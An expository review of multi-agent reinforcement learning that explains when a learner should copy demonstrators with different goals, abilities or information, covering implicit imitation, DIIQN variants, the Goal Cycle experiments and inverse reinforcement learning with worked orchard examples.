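# Learning from other agents whose goals and skills differ from the learner's own

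## How an expert for one agent can mislead another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program or a robot, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, so an agent can also learn from the behaviour or advice of the others. Researchers call this social learning, a term biologists also use for animals. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of fish, which find safe food in unfamiliar water by watching where others of their species gather.

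Learning from other agents is attractive mainly because it reduces the need to explore. An agent that learns alone has to make every mistake itself, and on a road or in a factory some mistakes are dangerous. By watching a competent neighbour, it can avoid many of them.

A learner may be wrong to follow a skilled neighbour, since the neighbour may be good at something else. Most methods avoid this problem by assuming either that all the agents pursue the same goal or that a developer has picked out the experts in advance and recorded what they do, as in imitation learning, which trains an agent to reproduce an expert's behaviour. Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, argue that both assumptions are hard to satisfy in practice. Personal tutoring programs, for instance, serve students with different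 needs and keep their rewards private. They write that "an expert for one social learner may not be an expert for others".

The learner is the agent deciding whether to copy another agent. A demonstrator is any other agent whose behaviour the learner can observe, whether or not it means to teach. An expert is an agent that performs well as measured by its own reward, which may differ from the learner's.

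### Rewards, policies and action values

The usual model of a single agent's task is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in some state, such as its position and surroundings, and takes an action. It receives a reward, which is a number that the reward function assigns to the state and action. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

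An action can pay nothing now and a great deal later, so immediate reward is a poor guide to choice. The standard remedy is the action value, or Q-value. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a policy π as

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \,\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first step, $r_1$ the reward for the next, and so on. The action value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows π. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value.

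With several agents, the model becomes a Markov game. All agents act at once, their joint action determines what happens next, and each agent *i* has its own reward function, which may depend on every agent's actions. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) sorts these games by how the reward functions relate. A game is purely cooperative if all agents have the same reward function, and purely competitive if their rewards always sum to zero. Mixed-motive games put no restriction on the reward functions. Most of the trouble with copying arises in these games, because two agents' goals can be largely unrelated rather than shared or opposed.

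*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the field, points out that the best performance open to an agent in a Markov game depends on the choices of all the other players. Chen and colleagues therefore define a best response as the policy that does best for one agent while the policies of the others stay fixed. When the others are still learning, their policies change, and a policy that was once a best response may no longer work well.

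The value of an agent's *own* action is the useful quantity for deciding whether to copy another agent. *Scalable Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes this value as $Q_i(s,a)$, the return that agent *i* can expect from state *s* if it begins with action *a* while the others follow their policies.

### The gain from copying

Let *i* be the learner and *k* a demonstrator. In state *s* the demonstrator takes action $a_k$, and the learner, left to itself, would take $a_i$. The gain from copying is

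$$Q_i(s,a_k) - Q_i(s,a_i)$$

If the result is positive, copying helps the learner; if it is negative, copying hurts.

Both terms of the gain use the learner's action value, not the demonstrator's value $Q_k$. Even if $a_k$ is the best possible action by $Q_k$, the learner's gain from copying it may be positive, zero or negative. Whoever the demonstrator is, the learner can gain from copying only in states where it doesn't already take its own best action, which is why copying is most tempting for beginners.

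Suppose a learner earns a reward of 1 for each apple it finds and nothing for mushrooms. At a fork in its path, going left yields an apple half the time and going right yields one 60% of the time, so the expected rewards are 0.5 and 0.6. An expert mushroom picker turns left at the same fork, which is correct for the picker because the mushrooms grow there. If the learner copies the picker when it would otherwise have gone right, its expected reward falls by 0.1 per trip, and over a hundred trips it finds ten fewer apples on average.

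In practice the learner can only estimate the two numbers from its own trips, and the difference between 0.5 and 0.6 is small compared with the effect of chance on any single trip. By a rough calculation, the learner needs about 200 trips down each path before a gap of 0.1 equals two standard errors. Until then, it has little evidence of its own to weigh against a demonstrator that walks left every time.

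Mirzaei and colleagues saw something similar in simulated bandit problems, tasks with a single state where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. Their learner could see what other agents chose but not the rewards they received. In one test, the best of ten actions gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the second best with probability 0.7. The learner watched an agent that always took the best action, one that always took the second best, and one that was still learning. In the early trials it followed the second-best agent more often, and it stopped only as it became confident about the best action. A demonstrator is harder to dismiss when its favourite action is nearly right for the learner than when that action is terrible.

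The formula is less useful for longer tasks because it estimates the value of copying a single action, after which the learner returns to its own policy. For example, a demonstrator might fetch a ladder from a shed and then pick from tall trees. Copying only the walk to the shed gains nothing for a learner that would not go on to use the ladder. Such a learner would have to compare whole sequences of actions, because judging the demonstrator one step at a time could lead it to wrongly reject a good one.

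### Six reasons why copying fails

The mushroom picker misleads because it has a different goal. Other demonstrators can make the same left turn for quite different reasons.

*Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu et al., 2026) lists five ways in which two agents in the same game can differ: what they observe, how the environment changes their state, how they change the environment, what reward function they have, and what policy they follow. It counts two agents as having different objectives if their rewards differ for even one combination of state and joint action. By that test, an agent that earns 2 per apple has a different objective from one that earns 1, yet at the fork both rank the paths identically and can copy each other without loss. A difference between agents does harm only where it changes how they rank the available actions. This can happen at one fork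 and not at the next, so labelling a demonstrator "different" does not tell a learner whether copying it is safe at a particular fork.

Differences in ability can also mislead a learner, even when the other agent shares its goal. Suppose a second apple picker has exactly the learner's reward function but owns a ladder. The trees on the left are tall and full of fruit, so going left is worth 0.8 to this picker but still only 0.5 to the learner, which cannot reach the branches. A demonstrator can also mislead the learner by having fewer options. Mirzaei and colleagues simulated agents that could each choose among only three of the learner's ten actions. Such an agent may sensibly settle on the best of its three, but for two of the three agents they tested, that was not the learner's best action.

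Differences in information are less straightforward, because a better-informed demonstrator is often the one to follow. Suppose that left is worth 0.9 on one day in five, after a windfall, and 0.4 on the other days, which still averages 0.5. A demonstrator that can see the windfall from the road turns left on those days only. If the learner follows it at that moment, it gains 0.3 over the 0.6 it would get by going right. If the learner instead concludes that left is always better at this fork, it again loses an average of 0.1 a trip. It can't tell the two kinds of day apart, so it has copied the action without the condition that justified it. Following informed agents in the moment does help, though. Ndousse and colleagues recount an earlier experiment by Borsa and colleagues in which novices with an expert nearby beat solitary novices only when the expert used information hidden from them.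 A demonstrator can also have worse information than the learner, and turn left because it has not noticed that a storm stripped the trees there.

A demonstrator can also mislead because it lacks skill. Even with the learner's goal, abilities and information, it may turn left because it has not yet learned that right is better. A competent agent that is still exploring will also turn left occasionally, since many learning algorithms deliberately try inferior actions. Skill can also be partial, as when an agent knows every tree on the left and nothing about the right. Even so, Ndousse and colleagues found that novices could benefit from imperfect experts.

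An action can also be good only because of what the other agents are doing. Suppose the second apple picker has the same goal, reach, knowledge and skill as the learner, and that two pickers on the same path split what they find. The learner habitually goes right. The other picker would get 0.3 by joining it and 0.5 by going left alone, so its best response is to go left. If the learner copies that choice, the two share the left path, and the learner gets 0.25 instead of the 0.6 it got by going right alone. This loss of 0.35 is the largest in any of these cases, even though the two pickers are identical in every respect that a designer might think to check.

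The last reason is deliberate deception. A rival that wants the right-hand path for itself could turn left whenever the learner is watching, then switch to the right once the learner habitually goes left. The rival then goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and the learner from 0.6 to 0.5. Chelărescu adopts Bond and Robinson's definition of deception, "false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". The staged left turn fits this definition even though the agents exchange no words.

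### What one left turn reveals

All six demonstrators take the same visible action. A seventh possibility, which makes social learning worthwhile, is that the learner has misjudged the fork and left is the better way to apples.

A single observation does little to help the learner choose among the seven explanations. Suppose the learner considers them equally likely, at about 14% each. Suppose also that an unskilled demonstrator is equally likely to turn left or right and, for simplicity, that each of the other six explanations predicts a left turn with certainty. After the learner sees one left turn, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the demonstrator is unskilled to about 8% and raises the probability of each other explanation to about 15%.

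Seeing the demonstrator repeat the same behavior barely helps the learner explain it. Ten left turns in a row all but rule out a demonstrator that turns at random, since it would produce such a run about once in a thousand tries. But the run doesn't favor any of the other six explanations over the rest, and an unskilled demonstrator with a fixed bad habit would also turn left every time. The learner needs different observations to tell these explanations apart. A demonstrator that walks past apples without stopping probably has another goal, and one that changes sides when the other pickers do is probably responding to them. Deception is harder to detect because the learner would need to see how the demonstrator behaves when it has no audience, and the learner is itself an audience.

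The learner could skip all this if it saw the demonstrator's rewards, but in the settings that Mirzaei and colleagues consider, those rewards are private. The learner therefore has to judge others by its own estimates, which are least reliable at the start, when it has the most to gain from help.

The diagnosis matters because the learner also has to decide what to do at the next fork and next month, even though the immediate advice, "do not copy this left turn", is the same in most of the cases. An unskilled apple picker may become the best demonstrator in the wood with practice. The mushroom picker will never become a guide to apples at this fork, however good it gets, but it may know a safe way across the river that both it and the learner must cross. A deceiver may behave well for a long time before it deceives. A single score for how good an agent is would not distinguish these cases.

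### Two statements of the open problem

Two works from 2021 documented this problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning. In one, Ndousse and colleagues trained novices in the presence of experts and showed that, with the right training, the novices could learn from them. Two features of the set-up made this easier. All agents had the same reward function, although each collected its own reward and gained nothing from the others' success. Agents could also see how well others were doing, because an agent's colour shifted from red towards blue as it collected rewards and went back to red when it incurred a penalty. The researchers modelled this colour cue on prestige, the outward signs of success that people and animals use to choose whom to learn from.

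The two features depend on each other. When all agents share one reward function, a blue agent is good at the learner's own task, but otherwise the colour shows only that the agent is doing well by its own reward. The mushroom picker would turn deep blue on the left-hand path, and a learner that trusted the colour would follow the picker more confidently than if there had been no signal.

Ndousse and colleagues left to future work both "scenarios in which experts pursue different goals than the novices" and the question of how a learner could predict another agent's performance without prestige cues.

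Chelărescu identified the same gap while considering safety. His review uses "social learning" more broadly than usual, to include algorithms that let agents alter one another's rewards, and his main concern is that such influence invites manipulation. He identified the shared goal as a key assumption in the work of Ndousse and colleagues, and noted that an expert could demonstrate behaviour meant to lead a novice into a bad policy. He wrote that future research should look at "safely learning from experts that have divergent goals". The word "safely" makes this a stronger demand. A method that learns something useful from mushroom pickers on average could meet the first request but still fail this one if a single hostile demonstrator could ruin it.

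Progress since then has been uneven, and even a shared reward function does not guarantee that learners benefit from experts. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, put learners together with trained experts in a survival game with 22 achievements and the same reward rules for every agent. Learners that could see the experts averaged 14.44 achievements per episode, against 15.44 for learners that could not. Adding a training aid from Ndousse and colleagues raised the average for learners that could see the experts to 15.44 as well. The uncertainty on each number was more than one achievement, so there was no measurable effect either way. This is weaker evidence against social learning than it looks, because the experts averaged only 15.84. A learner that matched them would have gained 0.4 of an achievement, too little for the experiment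 to detect.

Mirzaei and colleagues study demonstrators with different goals and unknown skill, without prestige cues, but only in bandit problems, where a choice does not affect which choices are available later. They call their first results on tasks with many states promising but have not published them, and they say that adapting the method to such tasks needs more research.

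## What a learner can take from agents it should not copy

The mushroom picker at the fork is a poor guide to apples, but suppose it later wades across a river at a shallow spot. The learner has never tried the river and doesn't know that anyone can cross it. Watching the picker shows the learner where the river is shallow enough to wade, which is useful whatever the picker wanted on the far side.

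In a Markov decision process, the transition probabilities are separate from the reward function, so two agents with different reward functions can face the same transition probabilities. If they do, the sequence of states one agent passes through is evidence about the other's environment.

Evidence from a demonstrator has two limits. It covers only the places the demonstrator visits, and a mushroom picker has no reason to visit most of an orchard. It also shows only what the demonstrator can do, so a short learner who follows a tall picker into water could drown.

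### Implicit imitation

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (Price and Boutilier, 2011; first published 2003) describes a learner that watches a demonstrator move from state to state, without seeing which actions it takes. The learner uses these movements to improve its own model of the environment, then calculates the value of each state with its own reward function. Price and Boutilier call this implicit imitation because the learner never has to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour.

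The two agents can have different goals, although Price and Boutilier expect the method to help more when the goals are similar. Neither agent's actions may affect what happens to the other. The learner must also see the demonstrator's full state and know its own reward function well enough to score states it has never visited. For example, an apple picker meets this last condition if it knows that an apple is worth 1 before it has found any.

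The learner starts by counting. If it has seen the demonstrator leave state *s* ten times and arrive in state *t* on nine of them, it estimates the probability of that transition, $\Pr_m(s,t)$, at 0.9. It can then calculate what it would earn by moving as the demonstrator does:

$$V_m(s) = R_o(s) + \gamma \sum_{t} \Pr\nolimits_m(s,t)\, V_m(t)$$

Here $R_o$ is the learner's own reward and γ is the discount factor. The formula does not include the demonstrator's reward. If the learner can make the same moves, $V_m$ is a lower bound on what it can achieve, because it could always follow the demonstrator.

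The learner does not have to follow the whole way, however. Price and Boutilier therefore treat each of the demonstrator's steps as one more option beside the learner's own actions:

$$V(s) = R_o(s) + \gamma \max\left\{ \max_{a} \sum_{t} \Pr\nolimits_o(s,a,t)\,V(t),\;\; \sum_{t} \Pr\nolimits_m(s,t)\,V(t) \right\}$$

The inner maximum is over the learner's own actions, with probabilities $\Pr_o$ estimated from its own experience. The last sum is the value of copying the demonstrator's move. In both cases, *V* is the next state's value to the learner, so the learner can copy a single step from a trajectory and ignore the rest.

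In the river example, suppose the learner knows of an orchard worth 1, one step beyond the far bank, and nothing else gives it any reward. With γ at 0.9, the far bank is worth 0.9 to it. After seeing the picker step from the near bank into the ford and then to the far bank, the learner can value the ford at 0.81 and the near bank at about 0.73. The picker then walks on to a mushroom glade, which is worth nothing to the learner. This doesn't lower those values, because at the far bank the maximum selects the learner's own route to the orchard.

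The extra option helps early on, when the learner has spread its experience over many states and actions while the demonstrator has repeated the same few moves. It eventually becomes redundant, because one of the learner's own actions has the same effect as the demonstrator's move. The learner still has to find that action. It tries the one whose known results look most like the demonstrator's, and relies on exploration to correct a wrong guess.

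Price and Boutilier tested the method on grids where agents move from cell to cell. In one test, the demonstrator had a different start and goal from the learner, but its route ran through a shortcut the learner could also use. Cells beside the shortcut sent any agent that touched them back to the start, so an agent exploring at random almost never got through. Learners with and without a demonstrator both settled first on a long detour. The learner with a demonstrator then found the shortcut and reached its goal almost twice as often as the other. In another test, two demonstrators with different starts and goals each covered part of the learner's route. The learner combined the useful parts with some of its own exploration and learned much faster than it did alone.

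The learner saved the most steps when the two agents did share a goal, in a maze whose solution took 133 steps. It needed about 20,000 steps to build a reliable picture of the maze, compared with around 200,000 for a learner working alone.

### Where the demonstrator does not go

The formula can go wrong in places the demonstrator never visits. The learner has no observations there, so it falls back on its initial assumptions about what the demonstrator could do, and these can be far too optimistic. Price and Boutilier built a grid to trigger this failure. The goal was worth 1, and cells worth 5 were walled off so that no agent could enter them. The demonstrator walked around the outside of the walled cells. Because the learner initially assumed that the demonstrator might move in any of eight directions, it concluded that some unknown move led through the corners into those cells. It went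 to the spot and stayed there.

The remedy was to compare the two estimates cautiously. The learner calculates the value of its own best action and the value of the demonstrator's move, subtracts from each a penalty proportional to its uncertainty, and keeps whichever estimate is then higher. A move the learner has never observed carries a large penalty, so a little experience of its own is enough to outweigh that move. Without the penalty, the learner got stuck in the trap every time. With a penalty of five standard deviations, it always escaped and did only slightly worse than a solitary learner.

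This test protects the learner's estimates but not its choice of where to explore. States on the demonstrator's route look valuable sooner than states nobody has visited, so the learner explores near that route and may settle for it even if its own best route lies elsewhere.

To predict when this happens, Price and Boutilier defined a quantity called fracture. For every state in which the two agents' best actions differ, they count the steps to the nearest state in which the best actions agree, and average the results. They tested it on paths with loops, where the demonstrator had learned to take the upper side of each loop and the learner would do better on the lower side. With short loops and a fracture of 0.5, the learner found its best policy in nine runs out of ten. With a fracture of 1.7 and the same exploration setting, it never did. With more exploration, all ten runs succeeded even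 at a fracture of 6.

In theory, a learner that explores for long enough ends up with the same policy whether or not it watched another agent. In practice, designers cut exploration short to benefit from the demonstrator sooner, which is risky when the demonstrator has a different goal. Differing goals don't corrupt what the learner knows about the environment, but they can reduce its reward by influencing which parts of the environment it learns about.

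### When the learner cannot make the same move

Differences in ability cause an error that is harder to correct. If the demonstrator has a ladder and the learner does not, the learner may have watched the demonstrator climb a tree a hundred times and be quite certain where the climb leads. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty does not help, because the learner's only mistake is to assume that it can make the climb too. It therefore overestimates the value of standing under the tree and keeps going back there.

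Price and Boutilier (2001), in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning in Agents with Heterogeneous Actions*, had already proposed two additions for this case, and the later paper tests them in detail. One is a feasibility test, in which the learner compares the results of the demonstrator's move in each state with the results of each of its own actions. If the results of all its actions differ from those of the move by more than chance would explain, it stops counting the move as an option. Until it has enough data, it assumes that it can make the move. If this assumption is wrong, it tends to correct itself, because the inflated value draws the learner to the state where it can collect the missing data.

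The test made a large difference on an open grid where the demonstrator could move north, south, east and west but the learner could move only north, south, north-east and south-west. With the test, the learner reached its best performance much sooner than a solitary learner. Without it, the learner repeatedly got stuck trying to go east, and in the long run watching the demonstrator left it worse off than learning alone, which is called negative transfer.

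Rejecting a move can discard too much, however, because the learner may be able to reach the same place in several steps. The other addition, *k*-step repair, makes the learner search for such a path before rejecting the move. The learner first checks whether its own model already contains a path of at most *k* steps that rejoins the demonstrator's route. If not, it takes *k*² random steps from the blocked state, which on average move it about *k* steps away, and repeats this up to a fixed number of times. If it still finds no path, it permanently rejects the demonstrator's move.

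Price and Boutilier showed the value of this search with a river three steps wide, where each step in the water reduced the learner's reward by 0.2 and reaching the goal on the other side earned 1. The demonstrator entered the river with a move the learner could not make. A learner with only the feasibility test recognised this and avoided the water from then on. The learner with repair kept searching and lost reward for a while, then found a way across and quickly settled on the best route. A solitary learner found the goal in only one run out of ten. The search could also have been a waste, since the learner loses reward before it knows whether there is a way across.

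### Implicit imitation with neural networks

These methods keep a separate table entry for every state, which is impossible when states are screen images or continuous measurements. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) adapts the approach to deep Q-networks (DQN), which use a neural network to estimate action values. Its basic algorithm is the Deep Implicit Imitation Q-Network (DIIQN).

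DIIQN starts with transitions recorded from demonstrators, again without actions. After each transition of its own, the learner looks for similar recorded transitions. If its own transition is the closest match so far to a recorded one, it labels the recorded one with the action it just took and stores the distance between the two as an estimate of how wrong the label might be. For each of its own steps, it then picks a recorded transition that began in a similar state.

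The network trains on both, and a confidence weight Φ divides the influence between them:

$$L = \Phi\, L_e + (1-\Phi)\, L_a, \qquad \Phi = \min\left(\Delta Q \cdot w,\; \epsilon\right)$$

$L_a$ is the usual training error on the learner's own transition, and $L_e$ is the corresponding error on the demonstrator's. ΔQ compares the two actions using the learner's own action values. ΔQ is close to 1 if the demonstrator's action looks much better, close to 0 if it looks much worse, and 0.5 if they look equal. The factor *w* rises from 0 to 1 as the network trains on that region of states, because early action values are unreliable. The ceiling ε is 1 when the inferred action is a perfect match and falls as the match gets worse.

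Suppose ΔQ is 0.8, the network has trained on the region 1,000 times, and full confidence is set at 150,000 times. Because *w* grows logarithmically, it is about 0.58, so ΔQ times *w* is 0.46. If the matching error is 10% of its maximum, the ceiling is 0.9 and Φ stays at 0.46. If the error is 70%, the ceiling lowers Φ to 0.3.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis tested DIIQN on five simplified Atari games with deliberately mediocre demonstrators. After 5 million steps, DIIQN earned 24% to 130% more reward per episode than DQN alone in every game except Freeway, which DQN learned easily without help. In Space Invaders, where the demonstrators averaged 95, DIIQN reached 115 with 15,000 recorded transitions, 170 with 30,000 and 186 with 100,000. The confidence weight rose over roughly the first 1.5 million steps, stayed high for another million, and then fell almost to zero as the learner overtook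 its demonstrators. In the games where the researchers compared them, three methods that only imitate did no better than the demonstrators.

None of these experiments gave the demonstrators a different goal. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list shared goals among the assumptions they take from Price and Boutilier, although Price and Boutilier did not assume shared goals. The added assumption also appears in $L_e$, which, as written in the paper, combines the demonstrator's transition with the reward the learner received for its *own* step. At the fork, a learner that went right and found an apple would credit that apple to the demonstrator's left turn. The error is small where every step gives the same reward, as in most of a maze. To use DIIQN with demonstrators that have different goals, a designer would have to score the demonstrator's transition with the learner's reward function, as implicit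 imitation originally did.

HA-DIIQN, the extension for agents with different actions, uses the same two ideas as the 2001 work, although the paper describes the problem as one that implicit imitation research had not addressed. HA-DIIQN treats a recorded transition as infeasible if nothing the learner has done comes close to matching it. This test is cruder than the original. A poor match may only mean that the learner hasn't visited that state yet, so the label can change as the learner explores.

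For each infeasible transition, HA-DIIQN searches the learner's stored experience for a path that meets the demonstrator's route further on. In one set of tests, the search covered up to four steps ahead for the learner and three for the demonstrator. If it finds such a path, the network trains on the path's first step instead of the infeasible transition. Because the learner has taken that step before, its action is known for certain and the ceiling ε is no longer needed.

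The two researchers compared the algorithms in a grid maze, where the learner and demonstrator shared some actions, and in Point Maze, a simulation of a rolling ball, where the only action they shared was doing nothing.

| Method | Grid maze, some shared actions: steps to best performance | Point Maze, no shared movements: final reward |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, no demonstrator | 121,000 | 0.83 |
| DIIQN | 90,000 | 0.83 |
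| HA-DIIQN | 43,000 | 0.95 |

With no movements in common, plain DIIQN gained nothing from the recordings, but they did no harm because poor matches kept the confidence weight low. HA-DIIQN gained in both mazes, and in Point Maze it reached its higher reward after 211,000 steps, compared with about 300,000 for the others.

These results are encouraging, but they come from only two mazes, each with a clear route to a shared destination. The method also needs a sensible measure of distance between states, which designers may have to choose by hand, and searching the stored experience becomes computationally demanding as it grows.

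### Why ordinary deep learners miss the demonstration

Implicit imitation gives the learner a procedure for using other agents' movements. In many shared environments the learner has no such procedure, and other agents are just part of what it sees. In 2021, Ndousse and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone usually would not teach an agent to make use of these other agents, and they gave a mathematical reason.

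In one example, an agent in a room must pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal, and it earns a reward only at the goal. A novice sees an expert open the door, which the novice would be unlikely to do by chance. If the novice then fails to reach the goal, it earns no reward for the episode.

Many algorithms learn by policy gradient, which makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. The update is

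$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t$$

where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters and $R_t$ is the reward collected after time *t*. If every $R_t$ is zero, every term in the sum is zero, and the open door changes nothing in the network.

Q-learning, which learns action values directly, has a similar problem. It moves an action's value towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. A new network starts with small random values, so a demonstration may have a slight effect at first. But as the novice continues to receive no reward, all its values shrink to zero. The target for opening the door is then 0 + γ × 0 = 0, which the network already predicts for every state and action, so training does not push it to represent an open door differently from a closed one.

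Ndousse and colleagues repaired this by giving the network a second task: predicting what it will see next. From the current view $s_t$ and the novice's action $a_t$, extra layers produce a prediction $\hat{s}_{t+1}$, and training reduces the average error

$$J = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \left| s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1} \right|$$

When the expert opens the door unexpectedly, the novice's prediction error is positive even though the novice earned no reward. Reducing this error changes the layers that the prediction task shares with the policy. To predict well, the network also has to anticipate what other agents will do, without labels showing which parts of the image are agents.

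As in implicit imitation, the learner gets facts from others and takes its values from its own reward, but it uses the facts less directly. Price and Boutilier's learner can work out that the far bank is valuable before crossing the river. The network only learns a better description of what it sees, and it still has to earn some reward before its policy improves. The prediction error doesn't depend on the expert's goal, so the repair could in principle work with a mushroom picker, but Ndousse and colleagues tested it only with agents that had the same reward function.

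Borsa and colleagues (2019) trained novices without a prediction task, and these novices gained only from an expert that had information hidden from them. One plausible reason is that following such an expert leads a novice to rewards it could not easily find by itself, and ordinary reinforcement learning can respond to those rewards.

### The Goal Cycle experiments

Ndousse and colleagues tested their fix in a game called Goal Cycle, which they designed so that an agent exploring alone would lose a lot of reward. Three identical goal tiles appear in random places on a 13 by 13 grid. An agent earns 1 point for the first tile it reaches and for each further tile it visits in the correct order, and it loses 1.5 points for each wrong one. The agent cannot see the correct order, so it can either try one and risk the penalty or watch another agent, whose colour shows how well that agent has been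 doing.

The penalty was so severe that the researchers could not train experts in the full game from the start. They began with a lower penalty and raised it gradually. Novices then trained alongside two of these experts. Each novice saw only a small area around itself and had no other access to what the experts saw or did.

Solitary learners failed even with the prediction task. In every run, they learned to visit one tile, collect the reward of 1 and stop. Novices that trained beside experts without the prediction task did the same. The argument about zero rewards does not fully explain these failures, since every agent could earn a reward from the first tile. The penalty for a wrong second tile probably contributed as well.

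Of five runs in which novices had both experts and the prediction task, differing only in their random starting conditions, most ended above the experts' score and the others learned almost nothing. The paper is inconsistent about the exact count. A caption reports four successes out of five for a variant that reconstructs the current view, but according to the text, most runs with next-state prediction beat the experts, and prediction worked better than reconstruction. Either way, an average over the five runs would describe none of them well, and a designer who trained a single agent would run a real risk of getting one that learns almost nothing.

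The successful novices beat the experts by waiting while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties for its mistakes, then following once the correct order was clear. This strategy only works if another agent explores. It also depended on the penalties. Without them, novices learned to solve the task alone and did not come to rely on experts.

Novices that trained beside imperfect experts also did better than solitary learners, but only one run in five exceeded those experts' score.

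The researchers then moved the trained agents into three new environments without further training. One was Goal Cycle with four tiles, which has six possible orders instead of two. The others were a set of four rooms and a maze, both with walls and a single goal. Each environment had new experts skilled in it. Novices that had learned to follow experts did better than agents trained alone and agents trained to imitate recorded experts. In the four-tile game and the maze, they also did better than the experts they had learned from. With four tiles, those experts repeatedly visited tiles in the wrong order and ended with large negative scores.

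In another maze test, the researchers added two agents that moved at random, and the novices still outperformed the other methods. This shows that the novices had some ability to ignore unskilled agents. But every expert they met had the same goal as they did, so the test does not show whether they could recognise a skilled agent heading for a different goal.

Early in training, the novice whose progress the paper traces in detail could solve the three-tile game alone. After about 500,000 episodes beside experts, it began to do worse alone, although it kept improving with experts. It had learned to follow when an expert was present and to avoid exploring when none was. A designer who tested it only with experts present would have missed this decline, so measures of reliance need to include tests without them.

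Ndousse and colleagues reduced the agent's dependence on experts by having it spend, from about 500,000 episodes onwards, 75% of its episodes alone and 25% with experts. It kept its ability to use experts in both the three-tile and the four-tile games. When playing alone, it did better than agents that had never trained with others, because those agents had never discovered the correct strategy. The detailed comparison follows only this agent, from one of the successful runs, and the researchers did not test other proportions, so the results don't establish 75% as a recommended setting.

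## Working out what another agent wants and using its behaviour for a different goal

Implicit imitation uses a demonstrator's movements but ignores the reasons for them, so it helps little in places where the learner has never seen the demonstrator. A learner that knew the demonstrator was looking for mushrooms could predict which way the demonstrator would turn in another wood, and could work out which of the demonstrator's habits serve only to find mushrooms.

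Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so every method needs an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. Most methods assume that the agent is soft-optimal, also called Boltzmann-optimal, which means that it chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value:

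$$\pi_k(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q_k(s,a)}{\sum_{b} \exp Q_k(s,b)}$$

A soft-optimal agent may pick either of two actions that are nearly equally good, but it seldom picks one that is much worse. The method then searches for the reward function that makes the observed actions most probable.

### Agents with several goals

If a designer fits a single reward function to the pooled records of apple pickers and mushroom pickers, it will describe an agent that wants some of each, and no such agent may exist in the wood. Fitting a separate reward function to each agent avoids this problem, but each agent visits only part of the wood and leaves few records.

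In multi-intention inverse reinforcement learning, as *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) formulates it, each demonstration comes from a soft-optimal agent with one of *K* reward functions. The method has to find the reward functions and determine which one lies behind each demonstration. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) builds on an early version by Babes and colleagues (2011), which alternates between grouping the demonstrations by reward function and refitting the reward functions.

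Suppose that, on the current estimates, an agent that wants apples turns left at a fork 30% of the time and an agent that wants mushrooms turns left 80% of the time. One agent turns left on all three of its trips. If the two goals are equally common, Bayes' rule gives a 95% probability that this agent wants mushrooms. The algorithm then refits both rewards, giving this agent's records a weight of 0.95 for the mushroom reward and 0.05 for the apple reward. It recalculates each agent's probabilities with the new rewards and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

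The designer may not know how many goals there are. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) infers the number from the data, and its experiments showed that guessing too high or too low matters. An agent may also change its goal partway through a trip, so the *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) assigns a goal to every step. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) separates what individual agents want from constraints that all of them respect. A learner with unusual tastes can use the constraints directly, since a bog that every kind of picker walks around is probably worth avoiding.

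Each agent can also have its own goal, as long as the goals share some components. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a separate reward function for each agent but assume that the agents' tendencies to choose one action over another are mixtures of a few shared patterns. One agent's records can then fill gaps in another's. For example, if apple pickers never enter the west wood, agents that do can show how the patterns apply there, provided they differ enough from one another to reveal every pattern. With 128 agents, the method ran up to 13 times faster than one that fitted each agent separately.

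This saving requires that the agents be soft-optimal and share one environment, and that the designer know which agent produced each record. In every state, a particular weighted average of each agent's rewards must also equal a figure the designer knows beforehand. Without that last condition, several reward functions would explain an agent's choices equally well.

Working out what agents want is harder when their actions affect one another. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) learns a separate value function for each agent, averaged over what the others might do. But as *DIML* (2026) notes in its review of the field, many sets of reward functions can explain the same equilibrium, a situation in which every agent is playing a best response to the others. For example, a picker on the left-hand path may like what grows there or may be avoiding a crowd on the right.

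### Features and preferences

A learner that works out that another agent wants mushrooms still needs a way to use that agent's behaviour to find apples. *PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) provides one by splitting each agent's reward function into a part that all agents share and a part specific to that agent. The learner sees the other agents' states and actions, labelled by agent, but does not know their rewards, goals or skill.

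The shared part is a list of features φ(*s*,*a*), which records what happens when any agent takes action *a* in state *s*. In the orchard, the list might hold the number of apples picked and the number of mushrooms picked. The individual part is a preference vector *w*, with one weight per feature. Agent *k*'s reward is the weighted sum

$$R_k(s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot w_k$$

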